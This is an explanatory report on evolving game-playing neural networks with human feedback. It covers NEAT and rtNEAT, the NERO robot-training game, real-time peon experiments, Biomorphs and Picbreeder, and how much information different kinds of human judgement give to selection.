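# Evolving game-playing neural networks with live human feedback

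## Neural networks, evolution and human choice

Neuroevolution trains neural networks by selecting, varying and copying them instead of by following a gradient. In video games, it usually produces a controller, a neural network that turns what a game character senses into actions. A formula called the fitness function ordinarily scores each controller so that the better ones can breed. In interactive evolution, a person does some or all of the selecting, often while watching the characters on screen. Much of the founding work dates from 2000 to 2016. Its central problem was how to improve behaviour that people can recognise as good but cannot specify, and the same problem has since come up in training AI systems on human preferences.

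Neuroevolution was in commercial games by the mid-1990s, when players of Creatures bred and raised virtual pets whose neural networks could learn new behaviour. *Neuroevolution in Games* (Risi and Togelius, 2014) surveyed the field and found that the vast majority of the work used networks to play a game or to control a character in one. Some of those networks only rate possible positions, as in checkers, and a search program chooses the move. The controllers relevant to this report choose the action themselves.

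### What a controller does

For example, a character might have to reach a flag in a yard with walls. It has three sensors, each giving a reading between 0 and 1. One detects a wall ahead, with higher readings for nearer walls, and the other two detect a flag to the left and a flag to the right. The network has one output, and the character turns left if it is negative and right if it is positive. The simplest network multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results.

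Suppose the weights are 2 for the wall, −1 for the flag on the left and 1 for the flag on the right. When the left flag input is 0.5 and there is no wall, the sum is −0.5 and the character turns left, towards the flag. If the wall input then rises to 0.8, the sum becomes 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the character turns right to get round the wall. With a wall weight of 0.2, the sum would have been −0.34 and the character would have kept turning towards the flag. The behaviour comes entirely from the three weights, as nobody wrote a rule about walls.

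In this small network, the wall's weight has only one sign, so a wall always pushes the character the same way, even when going round the other side would be shorter. To choose a side based on where the flag is, the network needs a hidden node, a unit between the sensors and the output that can respond to a combination of wall and flag.

*The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, gives the general formula y = F(x, W), where x is the sensor readings, y is the actions, and the weights W determine which actions follow from which readings. The network repeats this calculation at every step of the game. Real controllers have many inputs and outputs. In NERO, a 2005 game in which players train teams of robots, each robot senses enemies and teammates by sector, the distance to walls, whether its weapon is on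 target and where the nearest fire is coming from. It can move forward or back, turn and shoot.

### One generation of evolution

Evolution starts with a population of controllers, say 100, whose weights are random. Each plays the game once, in a run called a trial, and the fitness function gives the result a numerical score, such as how close the character came to the flag. Selection keeps the best 20, and offspring fill the other 80 places.

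Crossover makes a child by taking each weight at random from one of two parents. Parents with weights (2, −1, 1) and (0.2, −1.5, 0.7) might produce the child (2, −1.5, 0.7). Mutation then changes a weight or two at random, perhaps turning 0.7 into 0.9. The new population goes back into the game and the cycle repeats, typically hundreds or thousands of times, according to Risi and Togelius.

The fitness function only has to give one number at the end of the trial, so nobody needs to know the right action at any given moment. This suits games, where the right action is often unknown, and human judges, who can say that one agent did better than another without being able to say which turn was the mistake. Gradient training usually performs better when the right answers are known. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the textbook reports test accuracies of 98.9% for a gradient method, 98.1%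 for the best evolutionary method and 82.4% for a simple genetic algorithm, all from single runs.

A single trial is also an unreliable measure of a controller. In the textbook's example, a simulated two-legged walker crosses random terrain, and a weak controller can survive because it happened to get an easy map. When fitness was averaged over 16 trials, the final controller scored above the 300 points that count as solving the task, compared with about 220 to 230 for the best controller without averaging. Averaging required sixteen times as many trials, which are easier for a computer to run than for a person to watch.

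### NEAT

When only a network's weights evolve, someone must guess how many hidden nodes the task needs. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) presented NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT), a method that also evolves the network's structure. NERO and several other interactive systems build on NEAT.

A NEAT genome is essentially a list of connections. Each entry records where the connection starts, where it ends, its weight, whether it is switched on, and a serial number. Mutation can alter weights, connect two unconnected nodes or add a node. To add a node, NEAT switches off an existing connection and places the new node between its two ends. The new connection into the node has a weight of 1 and the one out of it has the old weight, so the network behaves much as it did before.

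The serial numbers, or historical markings, make crossover work. Two networks can do the same job with their hidden nodes in a different order, and crossing [A, B, C] with [C, B, A] can produce [C, B, C], which has lost A. There are n! such orderings for n hidden nodes, and the problem is worse when the parents differ in size. Stanley and Miikkulainen solved this by giving each new connection the next number from a global counter, which all its descendants inherit. If the same change arises twice in one generation, both copies get the same number. Two genes with the same number therefore represent the same structure, even if their weights differ. At crossover, NEAT lines the parents up by number. The child inherits matching genes at random from either parent and everything else from the fitter one.

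Species protect new structure. A fresh node or connection usually makes a network worse at first, because its weights have not had time to adjust, and in open competition it would soon disappear. NEAT therefore measures how far apart two genomes are:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

E and D count the genes that only one of the two genomes has. E (excess) counts those numbered beyond the other genome's range, and D (disjoint) counts those within it. W is the average difference in weight between matching genes, and N is the size of the larger genome, or 1 when both have fewer than 20 genes. In most of the 2002 experiments c₁ and c₂ were 1, c₃ was 0.4, and a network joined a species if it was within 3 of that species' representative. Two small networks with one excess gene, two disjoint genes and an average weight difference of 0.5 are 1 + 2 + 0.2 = 3.2 apart, so they belong to different species.

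NEAT then divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, and gives each species offspring in proportion to the sum of its members' adjusted fitnesses. Suppose 50 established networks score 10 each and 5 newcomers with an extra node score 6 each. After the division, the two species' totals are 10 and 6, so of the next 55 networks, about 34 go to the old species and 21 to the new one. The new species grows despite its lower scores, which gives its networks' weights time to improve.

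The remaining part is growth from simple networks. Every network starts with no hidden nodes, like the three-weight controller above, and structure accumulates only where it survives selection. The search therefore starts with few weights to tune and adds more only as needed.

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested the method on pole balancing, in which a network pushes a cart left and right so that two poles hinged to it stay up. They then took out one component at a time:

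| Version of NEAT | Average trials to a solution | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random starting structures | 23,033 | 5% |
| No species (and random starting structures) | 25,600 | 25% |
| No growth (ten hidden nodes from the start) | 30,239 | 80% |

The averages leave out failed runs, so they make the weaker versions look better than they were. The version without species also had to start from random structures, so it is best compared with the version that changed only the starting structures. It needed few extra trials by that comparison but failed much more often. Crossover contributed least. The serial numbers were introduced for crossover, but they also make the species possible.

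NEAT's results against other methods were mixed on this version of the task. The best fixed-structure method needed 3,800 trials, about as many as NEAT. When the networks could no longer sense velocities, NEAT needed 33,184 trials and the fixed-structure method 169,466. Most of that gap came from the fixed-structure method getting stuck and restarting, about four times per solution. Without the restarts, the two ran at similar speeds.

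More than two hundred later methods build on NEAT, according to the textbook, and people still run the original. *TensorNEAT* (2025) describes a library for running it on graphics processors. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (2025) used that library with mutations that delete structure as well as add it, and with populations of up to 5,000 networks, compared with 150 in most of the 2002 experiments. In games, *Evolving Neural Controllers for Xpilot-AI Racing Using Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies* (2025) reports lap times up to 32% better than at the start of evolution, which is a weak baseline.

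### When nobody can write the fitness function

Everything so far depends on somebody being able to write down what "better" means. That was difficult even for pole balancing, which has about as clear a goal as a task can have. When velocities were hidden, a network could keep the poles up by jerking the cart back and forth, without working out how fast anything was moving. Gruau and colleagues, who had set the task in 1996, did not want that solution and had to find a formula that would discourage it. As Stanley and Miikkulainen recount, they wrote a new fitness function, F = 0.1f₁ + 0.9f₂. The first term, f₁, is the share of 1,000 time steps for which the poles stay up. For any run of at least 100 steps, f₂ is 0.75 divided by the summed displacement and speed of the cart and the long pole over the last stretch of about 100 steps, so it rises as the motion dies down.

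Game characters are harder. *Interactive Neuroevolution*, another chapter of the same textbook, points to behaviour that is complex and many-sided, or that depends on believability or looks. No sensor in the game measures whether a guard seems alert. Even when a designer can measure each aim, they still have to combine the measurements into one number by deciding, for example, how many hits taken one enemy destroyed is worth. Each such decision sets a weight in the formula, and different weights produce different characters. Often the designer finds out which weights were wrong only by watching the characters that evolve.

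The argument for interactive evolution is that if people are going to watch the networks play and object to their behaviour anyway, those objections can be used for selection. This assumes that people can reliably recognise good behaviour even when they cannot describe it, which needs to be tested.

### Biomorphs and the basic loop

The best-known early example has no neural network in it. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the Biomorphs program in 1986, in Pascal on an Apple Macintosh Plus, according to *Revived from near extinction*, a web page about a later version. He wanted to get across how much cumulative selection can achieve. As Dawkins, in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, describes it, about nine genes governed a routine that drew a branching, tree-like figure. The screen had a parent in the middle and its offspring around it. (He remembered eight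 of them; there were fourteen.)

In each round of the loop, the program displays offspring that are slightly mutated copies of the parent. The person chooses one, and it becomes the parent for the next round. Each figure has a single parent, so there is no crossover. There is also no score, and the person never has to say why they like a figure or how much they prefer it.

However, people can choose only from the variants that mutation produces. Bullock (2006) recounts that Dawkins presented his biomorph program at the first Artificial Life meeting as a way to explore how readily a population profits from small mutations. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, a later study of biomorphs, found that random mutation strongly favours simple shapes. In its simulations, a moderately good shape that appeared often could take over the population instead of a better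 one that appeared rarely. Selection in that study was simulated, but a person choosing shapes on a screen faces the same bias towards simple ones.

Later systems used human choices to evolve neural networks. On the website Picbreeder, people breed images that neural networks draw, and NEAT supplies the mutations and crossover. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that Picbreeder does not divide its population into species, because its users look for such different things that their choices keep the population varied. *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026) replaces the human chooser with a vision-language model, an AI system that takes in images as well as text, and compares it with nine students. The students saw two image sequences, one above the other, and picked the one that better fitted a given term. The study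 does not treat their choices as ground truth.

Controllers take longer to evaluate than pictures, because people can compare fifteen pictures at a glance but have to watch each controller act. At ten seconds each, the 3,600 trials that NEAT needed for pole balancing would take ten hours to watch. User fatigue, the decline in a person's willingness or care as they make more judgements, sets in far sooner.

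### Where a person can enter

Choosing parents is only one way to steer. People have entered the process at five points:

1. Selecting agents. The person picks which ones breed, as in Biomorphs.
2. Scoring agents. The person gives a mark, a reward or a punishment for what an agent did, and evolution uses it as the fitness.
3. Setting what is rewarded. NERO players move sliders for aims such as approaching the enemy or avoiding fire, and the sliders set the weights in the fitness function. rtNEAT, a real-time version of NEAT, meanwhile replaces the robots one at a time as the game goes on.
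4. Giving rules or demonstrations. A rule about turning right at walls can become a small piece of network that the system splices into every controller. Or the person drives the character for a while, and training pulls the network towards the recorded actions.
5. Changing the task. The person adds a wall, or swaps a stationary enemy for a moving one.

Only selecting and scoring are ratings of behaviour. At the other three points, the person supplies an aim, some know-how or a harder exercise, and a formula can still do all the scoring. The distinction is easy to miss because people constantly judge behaviour as they watch. A NERO player who sees the team bunching up and raises the slider for spreading out has judged those robots, but the system receives only a new weight.

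If players train good teams with sliders and walls, their success is not evidence that people rate behaviour well. Rating and setting sliders also lead to different mistakes. A careless rater may favour the wrong agent in one round and the right one in the next, whereas a badly set slider rewards the wrong behaviour in every trial until somebody moves it.

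## Evolving agents while a game is being played

A slider can steer evolution only if evolution is still running when the player moves it. In most games that used machine learning, developers trained the characters in advance, and they no longer learned in the finished game. In *Online Interactive Neuro-Evolution*, Agogino, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2000) let the networks keep evolving during play. Their 1998 technical report, *Real-time Interactive Neuro-evolution*, describes the experiments in detail.

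### Peons, mines and an enemy

The game was a small imitation of Warcraft II. Thirty workers, called peons, left a base to look for gold mines while an enemy hunted them. A peon that touched the enemy died, and one that reached a mine returned at once to the base and set out again. In the commercial game, peons would walk in a long line to a mine where an enemy was waiting and die one after another. Agogino and colleagues gave each peon a neural network with eight inputs and two outputs. The inputs were the average distances to the mines and to the enemy in each of four directions. One output set how far the peon moved north or south, and the other set how far it moved east or west.

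The fitness function scored each peon while it was still alive:

fitness = (100 × mines found − 1,000) / age

The formula subtracts 1,000 points from every peon at birth, so a peon's score is negative until it reaches its tenth mine. A peon that has found 12 mines in 400 time steps scores 200/400 = 0.5. If it keeps up that pace and reaches 24 mines in 800 steps, it scores 1,400/800 = 1.75. The formula therefore favours peons that survive longer as well as those that find mines quickly.

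Whenever a peon died, a new one replaced it. Four times out of five, the new peon was a copy of one highly ranked peon, and otherwise it was a cross between two. One new peon in five also had random changes made to some of its weights.

For comparison, the researchers evolved a population in advance on 16 scenarios, combining four mine layouts with four enemy strategies. This took more than 20 hours. They then made two copies of the result, froze one and let the other keep evolving during play. The table gives the number of mines found per 100 peons sent out, which roughly measures how many survived the journey.

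| Scenario | Frozen population | Evolving population |
|---|---|---|
| Simple enemy, both mines south of the base | about 90 | about 90 |
| Enemy often close to the base | about 30 | over 60 |
| A new layout that neither population had met | under 20 | up to 90 |

Averaged over the 16 scenarios, the evolving population was significantly better than the frozen one after about three seconds of play. It improved significantly in ten of them, mostly those where the frozen population did worst. A population that started from random weights overtook the frozen one after about three minutes. When the researchers switched scenarios mid-game, the evolving peons did worse for a few seconds, but never worse than the frozen ones.

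The evolving peons had an easier job because they only had to suit the current scenario, while the frozen population had to cope with all 16. This is a real advantage of learning during play, and it explains how a few minutes of evolution could beat 20 hours. The experiments are weaker evidence about interaction with people, because four fixed programs controlled the enemy in place of the intended human player. People play inconsistently, which would have affected the scores. The tests therefore show that the peons could adapt to a changed game, but not whether they could keep up with an opponent who was also adapting to them.

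Short videos of the game on the Neural Networks Research Group's *Peon Demos (from about year 2000)* page show the same pattern. Peons that evolved while the enemy stood still die in large numbers when it first moves, then find a way around it 20 or 30 seconds later. The enemy's strategy is again fixed. In a harder exercise, the mine and the enemy both circle the base. The peons learned this in a few minutes, but only when the fitness function's settings were exactly right.

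### Replacing one agent at a time

The peons died often enough to make room for their successors. A game where characters survive needs another way to determine when to introduce a new network. Ordinary NEAT tests the whole population and then replaces it, so players would see every character change its behaviour at once, and then no character would improve until the next generation was complete.

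*Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2005) describes rtNEAT, a method that replaces one agent every few moments during play. This is possible because all the characters in a video game play at once, so their scores come in continuously. Each agent keeps the same network until it is replaced, and rtNEAT tries new behaviors by adding new agents. Standard reinforcement learning instead makes existing agents try a random action now and then, so a player would see a familiar character do something inexplicable.

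The difficulty was that NEAT hands out offspring to its species a whole generation at a time. rtNEAT has to get the same effect from single births. At regular intervals it takes six steps:

1. It divides each agent's fitness by the number of agents in its species, as NEAT does.
2. Among the agents above a minimum age, it removes the one with the lowest adjusted fitness.
3. It recalculates the species averages, because one species has just lost a member.
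4. It chooses a parent species at random, with a probability equal to that species' average fitness divided by the sum of all the averages. Two members of the species produce one child.
5. It adjusts how similar two networks must be to share a species, and regroups the agents.
6. It puts the child's network into the game.

The second step uses adjusted fitness to protect new structure. In the earlier example, 50 established networks scored 10 each and 5 newcomers scored 6 each. If rtNEAT compared raw scores, it would remove a newcomer. Dividing each score by the size of the network's species gives the established networks 0.2 each and the newcomers 1.2, so rtNEAT removes an established network instead. The new species then has a 6 in 16 chance of producing the child. Over many births, each species gets about the share of offspring that NEAT would have given it.

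The regrouping keeps the number of species steady, which matters more in a small population. The target in NERO is four. Two networks count as the same species if the distance between them is within a threshold, which the program raises by 0.3 when there are too many species and lowers by 0.3 when there are too few. NEAT can apply a new threshold at the next generation, but rtNEAT has no generations, so it reassigns every network to a species. In NERO, it does this after every five replacements.

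### How often to replace an agent

The minimum age gives each agent a chance to show what it can do. Stanley and colleagues set it by watching how long an agent needed to carry out a substantial behaviour. Replacement has to be slow enough for agents to reach that age, but fast enough that the player does not get bored.

Let m be the minimum age, n the number of time steps between replacements and |P| the size of the population. In any period of m steps, m/n new agents arrive. All of them are still in the game at the end of it, because rtNEAT does not remove agents that young, and every other agent is older. So m/n agents are too young to judge, and as a fraction of the population they make up

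I = m / (|P| × n)

Rearranging this gives the interval between replacements:

n = m / (|P| × I)

NERO has 50 agents and a minimum age of 500 steps, and its designers accepted that half the agents would be too young to be replaced at any time. The interval between replacements is therefore 500 / (50 × 0.5) = 20 steps, which matches the paper's appendix. The formula holds only once the game has been running for a while, because at the start every agent is too young and rtNEAT has to wait for the first ones to reach 500 steps.

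Stanley and colleagues recommend choosing I, the fraction of agents too young to be removed, and calculating the interval n from it, because too many untested agents would leave too few good parents. With a minimum age of 500 steps and an interval of 10, all 500/10 = 50 agents in the population would be too young to remove. Doubling the minimum age to measure each agent better would, for the same I, double the interval to 40 steps. Doubling the population to 100 would bring the interval back to 20, but the designers kept the population at 50 so that the computer could run all the agents at once.

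Others also evolved networks during play. Yannakakis, Levine and Hallam (2004), in *An Evolutionary Approach for Interactive Computer Games*, did so in a game where the player must escape predators. Olesen, Yannakakis and Hallam, in *Real-time challenge balance in an RTS game using rtNEAT*, tried to match the strength of computer opponents to the player's skill in a strategy game, and found rtNEAT effective but limited. Commercial developers mostly avoided evolving networks during play. Miikkulainen, Bryant and colleagues, in *Computational Intelligence in Games*, attributed this partly to a lack of spare computing power and partly to the risk that characters would learn odd habits and spoil the game. They also thought that researchers wanted agents that solved hard tasks, while developers wanted agents that looked intelligent.

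### How NERO scores its robots

NERO builds its gameplay around the learning. After training, the player sends 20 robots to fight another player's team. Work began at the University of Texas at Austin in October 2003, and the team released the game in June 2005. *Real-Time Evolution of Neural Networks in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Bryant and colleagues, 2006) reports more than 50,000 downloads by 2006. The original is still available, as is OpenNERO, an open-source version. *Interactive Neuroevolution* explains that OpenNERO also supports other learning methods, so that researchers can compare them in the same setting.

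Each robot's radar divides the full circle around it into slices. A slice gives a higher reading when an enemy is closer, and if it contains several enemies, the radar adds their readings together. The sensors for walls and enemy fire send out rays.

Robots could learn to aim, but this was slow, and it was unpleasant to watch them fire in all directions in the meantime. The designers therefore scripted aiming instead of evolving it. The script points the gun at whichever enemy within 30 metres is closest to the robot's heading, and the network decides only whether to shoot.

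All robots start their trials in the same part of the field, called the factory. When a robot's time is up, it goes back there and starts again, and rtNEAT swaps networks only in robots that have returned. Otherwise rtNEAT might put a new network in a robot already standing next to the enemy.

The player sets up the exercise by placing walls, flags and enemies on the field and moving the sliders. Raising a slider rewards a measured quantity, such as how close a robot gets to the enemy or how often it hits the target, and lowering it below the line punishes that quantity. Because these measurements come in different units, the game first converts each one to a Z-score, which is how many standard deviations the robot is above or below the average. It then multiplies each Z-score by its slider's value and adds up the results.

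For example, suppose the slider for approaching the enemy is at 1 and the slider for getting hit is at −0.5. One robot gets 1.5 standard deviations closer to the enemy than average. It also takes six hits, when the average is four and the standard deviation is two, so its Z-score for hits is 1. Its fitness is 1.5 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.0.

Z-scores stop a quantity from dominating merely because its numbers are large, but they have side effects. If every robot hits the target twice as often, all the Z-scores stay the same, so the player cannot tell from the fitness numbers that the team has improved. Rare events also get a lot of weight. If one robot in 50 hits the target once and the others never do, its Z-score is about 7, enough to outweigh a poor result on almost anything else, even if the shot was lucky. Since an average robot scores 0, many scores are negative, but the species rules work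 properly only on positive numbers. The scores therefore need to be shifted upwards before rtNEAT divides them.

A robot that survives for several trials gets a running average. After a plain average of the first few trials, the game updates its fitness like this:

new fitness = old fitness + (latest score − old fitness) / r

NERO sets r to 2, so each trial moves a robot's fitness halfway towards its latest score. A robot with a fitness of 4 that scores 10 twice in a row goes to 7 and then to 8.5. The last three trials carry seven-eighths of the weight, so the fitness adjusts quickly when the player changes the slider settings. But relying on so few trials also makes it noisy. If a robot's scores vary independently from trial to trial, its fitness is about as reliable as a plain average of three trials, whereas the walker in the earlier textbook example had sixteen.

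### Moving a slider and punishing a robot

The player can also single out individual robots. The game's manual, by the Neural Networks Research Group at the University of Texas at Austin, describes two commands for this. "Smite" gives one robot a heavy penalty and sends it back to the factory. "Converge" replaces every network in the team with a copy of one robot's network.

A slider changes the formula for all 50 robots at once. The player does not need to watch any particular robot, but has to do the designer's job of turning the behaviour they want into weighted measurements. No slider measures hesitation, so if the robots hesitate at corners, the player has to guess the cause, perhaps too harsh a penalty for getting hit, and then wait to see whether the guess was right. The manual lists six objectives, along with controls for how long a trial lasts and how near counts as "close". It advises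 giving the robots a few minutes to adapt and changing only one slider or one object at a time, which lets the player tell which change made the difference.

Punishing a robot is a judgement in the sense used in this report, and it needs no such translation. The player sees something they dislike and clicks on the robot responsible. But they must be watching the right robot at the right time, and must decide whether its network was at fault or another robot pushed it off course. The penalty applies to the whole network, so it doesn't show which action the player disliked. It also changes the score of only one network in 50, although the robot's relatives may well have the same habit. Punishment therefore works better for an occasional bad robot than for a fault that half the team shares.

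Converge is riskier because it copies one robot's network to all 50 robots based on a single judgement, and that robot may just have had a lucky trial. According to the manual, behaviour spread this way can be unstable. The game has a command to undo a converge. A third tool, the milestone, is meant to stop the robots from forgetting an earlier skill while they learn a new one.

Players produced the behaviours that Stanley and colleagues reported in 2005 by adjusting sliders, using objects on the field and driving an enemy with a joystick, so these behaviours are not evidence of how well punishment works.

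### What the robots learned

In the simplest exercise, robots are rewarded for approaching a single stationary enemy. Over ten runs starting from random networks, 90% of the robots were reaching the enemy after an average of 99.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 44.5 seconds. The researchers judged success partly by eye, but the change was easy to see. At first the robots scattered around the factory, and later they ran to the enemy in a stream.

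The next exercises added difficulties one by one. When players placed a gun turret, rewarded approaching it and punished getting hit, the robots learned to run around the stream of bullets and attack it from behind. When players added more and more walls, the robots learned to get through a maze. They did this without planning, by following any wall between them and the enemy until they came to an opening. The same robots could run through a second maze with a quite different layout, although, according to *Interactive Neuroevolution*, this works only if the maze has no deceptive traps.

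In another test, robots had learned to reach a flag through the shorter of two hallways. A player then drove an enemy into that hallway and shot at them. After two minutes, the robots were using the other hallway. Unlike the measured peon experiments, this test had a human opponent, but it is a single demonstration.

A classroom exercise from the University of Texas at Austin shows where such changes come from. The player first trains a team to go round a wall, and most of the robots end up on the same side, say the right. The player then blocks the right side with a second wall. The robots that were good at going right waste time in a corner, while the few that were bad at it spend more time near the enemy. These few have more offspring, and within minutes most of the team is going left.

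The same thing happens when the player moves a slider from "approach" to "avoid". Even in a team trained to charge, a few robots stand still, wander about or run away. *Interactive Neuroevolution* reports that these become the parents of the new team, and that avoidance takes over within a few reproductions. The change can be this quick because of how fitness is calculated. Suppose a robot that runs away has a Z-score of −2 for approaching, and a robot that charges has a Z-score of 2. With the slider at 1, their fitnesses are −2 and 2. The player then moves the slider to −1, and both robots keep behaving as before. After one trial, the running average brings both fitnesses to 0. After a second, the runaway has 1 and the charger has −1, which moves the runaway from the worst in the team to one of the best.

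This depends on having some bad robots to start with. Using converge removes them, and new ones appear only through mutation, so a team in which every robot does exactly what the player wants would be slow to learn anything else.

Some results were unplanned. When players trained the robots to avoid an enemy by chasing them with it, the robots ran away backwards while shooting. Stanley and colleagues explain that this way the robots could still see the enemy and fire at it. The robots probably didn't need to face the enemy to see it, because their radar covers all directions, but they did need to face it to shoot it. Backing away may also simply have been easier to learn, because a robot that already runs towards the enemy only has to reverse its forward output, while turning round to flee takes more changes. Watching the robots cannot show which explanation is right, even though the behaviour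 looks like a clever tactic.

Teams trained to avoid the enemy were also useful in battle. They retreated to the edge of the field, and if enough of them got there in time, they stood with their backs to the wall and shot down anyone who came near. Against a team trained to attack, they won three battles out of ten, lost six and drew one. In other teams, robots formed groups of three that advanced, fired and retreated together, although there was no slider for rewarding such groups.

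### What the player can see

Researchers who evolve networks usually want the single best one and may never look at the others. A NERO player watches all 50 robots at once and judges the team as a whole. The player can see whether half the robots reach the enemy or all of them get halfway, which an average score would not show. The player can also see some robots swing left on the way to the enemy and others swing right, partly because robots that all took the same path would keep bumping into one another.

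People can also recognise lucky successes that the fitness function rewards. Near the end of one of the peon films, a peon that is wandering aimlessly bumps into a mine. The formula counts this as a success and gives the peon a better chance of breeding, although its network probably only makes it walk in one direction. Anyone watching can tell that it was an accident, but the display may not help them, since it draws attention to the peon the formula ranks highest by showing it as a large square.

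Evolution is the hardest thing for the player to see. The designers wanted replacements to be largely invisible, and in NERO the robot's body stays while its network changes. A player following a promising robot may unknowingly be watching a different network after the robot's next visit to the factory. Half the robots are too young for rtNEAT to evaluate, and they look the same as the rest. The player can press the space bar to display numbers above the robots' heads, including fitness, rank, species and network size. The most useful is the serial number that each new network receives, because the player can use it to check whether a robot still has the same network.

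Individual robots are also hard to assess in a crowd. Each robot's path depends on where the others are, and with 50 of them on the field, none gets much attention. The manual recommends that players choosing a team save a single network, make a team entirely of its copies and try that team in a practice battle. Any habit the network has then appears in every robot at once.

Finally, players see only how the robots behave on the field they have built. Robots that had learned to attack turrets from behind looked competent in training. In battle, chases usually ended at the edge of the field, where the robots could not get behind an enemy with its back to the wall and had no effective response. One player noticed this and trained a team against a turret placed against a wall. Those robots learned to hover nearby, fire when the turret turned away and back off when it turned towards them. They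 won all ten battles against the team trained simply to attack, then won the first NERO tournament, held among the game's programmers.

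## Choosing, scoring and comparing behaviour by eye

NERO players guide evolution mostly with sliders and obstacles, and a formula scores the agents. When people judge the agents directly, the designer must decide what kind of judgement to collect. People can pick favourites from a panel, as in Biomorphs, or score each agent. They can also rank the whole panel, or watch two agents and say which is better. These judgements differ in how much information they give the program and how much work they take.

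### How much information a judgement carries

An answer that is equally likely to be any of n possibilities carries log₂ n bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit. The table gives the maximum number of bits for each kind of judgement when there are 12 agents.

| Judgement | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two agents | 2 | 1 bit |
| One favourite out of 12 | 12 | 3.6 bits |
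| Any number of favourites out of 12 | 4,096 | 12 bits |
| A mark from 1 to 5 for each of the 12 | about 244 million | 27.9 bits |
| All 12 in order | about 479 million | 28.8 bits |

The last figure is log₂(12!), because there are 12! ways to put 12 agents in order.

Picking one agent from 12 gives more information than comparing two, but takes longer. At ten seconds per agent, a person needs two minutes to watch all 12. In that time they could instead compare six separate pairs and provide up to 6 bits. However, the pick identifies a single parent, whereas the six comparisons leave six winners. Going from 12 agents to 24 doubles the viewing time and adds only 1 bit.

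A full ranking gets the most out of the same two minutes of watching, but it is hard work. Finding the favourite among 12 agents takes 11 comparisons. Putting all of them in order can take at least 29, since no comparison provides more than 1 bit. Comparing every possible pair is worse still, with 66 pairs for 12 agents and 780 for 40. Spreading the work over many people makes this feasible. Shaker, Yannakakis and Togelius (2013), in *Crowd-Sourcing the Aesthetics of Platform Games*, had players on the internet compare short levels of a Super Mario clone in pairs. There were 40 levels and 1,560 plays, exactly enough to compare every pair once. (The players were judging the levels, not the way a character behaved in them.)

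Real judgements carry less information than these maximums, which require that every answer was equally likely beforehand and that the choice depends entirely on what the agents did. Early in evolution, one agent may walk towards the flag while the other spins on the spot. A verdict that could be predicted with 95% confidence carries only about 0.29 bits. Later on, the agents descend from the same few parents and behave almost alike. The verdict is then hard to predict mainly because the person is choosing more or less at random, so it still carries little information. People also contradict themselves, which reduces the information further.

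Rankings probably lose the most information. Someone who has watched 12 agents may be sure of the best three and have no opinion about the other nine. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 ways to fill the first three places, so this person has provided 10.4 bits, and the other 18 or so bits in a full ranking are guesswork. If the program then breeds from the top three without regard to their order, it uses at most 7.8 bits.

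Marking twelve agents out of 5 gives almost as much information as ranking them, but only if the person uses all five marks equally often. Someone who gives every agent a 3 or a 4 provides at most 12 bits.

### Scores and ranks

If a person gives agents A, B and C marks of 1, 2 and 7, the program can choose parents by the order of the marks or by their size.

Mautschke (2019), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Controllers in Games*, a student seminar paper, describes two popular methods that need only the order. In ranking selection, a higher place gives an agent a better chance of breeding. The agents at the bottom keep a small chance, which stops the population from becoming uniform too quickly. In tournament selection, the program draws a small group at random and breeds from the best agent in it. The alternative is to make each agent's chance proportional to its score:

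chance of breeding = agent's score / sum of all scores

The next table shows what happens to the three agents when the person scores them more generously, or exaggerates the differences between them, without changing their ranking. Each tournament is between two different agents drawn at random.

| Marks for A, B and C | Chances in proportion to score | Chances by tournament |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7 | 10%, 20%, 70% | 0%, 33%, 67% |
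| 11, 12, 17 (ten added to each) | 27.5%, 30%, 42.5% | 0%, 33%, 67% |
| 1, 4, 49 (each squared) | 2%, 7%, 91% | 0%, 33%, 67% |

The tournament column never changes. A function that always turns a higher mark into a higher result keeps the marks in the same order, so anything the program calculates from that order alone also stays the same.

Proportional selection has no such protection. Multiplying every mark by the same positive number doesn't change an agent's chance of selection, because the sum of the marks grows by the same factor. But adding k to each of n marks that sum to S changes the chance of an agent with mark s from s/S to (s + k)/(S + nk). As k grows, every agent's chance approaches 1/n, so a higher mark gives less and less advantage.

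This matters with human judges because people use scales differently. One person's marks might run from 1 to 9 and another's from 6 to 9, even if they agree about every agent. It also affects NEAT, which allocates offspring to species in proportion to their adjusted fitness. In the earlier example, an old species scoring 10 received about 34 of the next 55 places and a new one scoring 6 received 21. If a person had given every network ten more points, the split would have been about 31 to 24.

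Selecting by rank ignores the size of the gaps between marks. Marks of 1, 2 and 7 lead to the same parents in the same proportions as marks of 1, 6 and 7, although the middle agent is poor in the first case and nearly the best in the second. Ranks also protect against changes in how the person marks only when those changes affect the whole panel. If the person becomes stricter halfway through, the agents they watch later drop in the order.

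### Breeding Super Mario

At the IT University of Copenhagen, Sørensen, Olsen and Risi tested the simplest kind of judgement on networks that control a game character. In *Breeding a Diversity of Super Mario Behaviors Through Interactive Evolution* (2016), casual users with no programming knowledge bred networks to play a version of Super Mario Bros., in which Mario runs and jumps through a level with gaps, coins and enemies.

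Mautschke's paper describes a program that showed the user nine short animations after each generation, each a recording of one controller playing. The user compared them and chose a favourite, and NEAT bred the next generation from that choice. Each Mario plays alone, which avoids the difficulty NERO players have with other agents getting in the way. The animations also let users rewatch a run.

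The network's inputs included a 3 × 3 grid of the squares around Mario, with a number between −1 and 1 for what each square contained, and the angle and distance to the two nearest enemies. Two more inputs indicated whether Mario was on the ground and whether he could jump. The outputs were the buttons of the original game: up, down, left, right, jump and fire. A button counted as pressed if its output exceeded 0.5, and if left and right both did, only the higher one counted. The network could therefore detect enemies from further away, but the ground only one square ahead.

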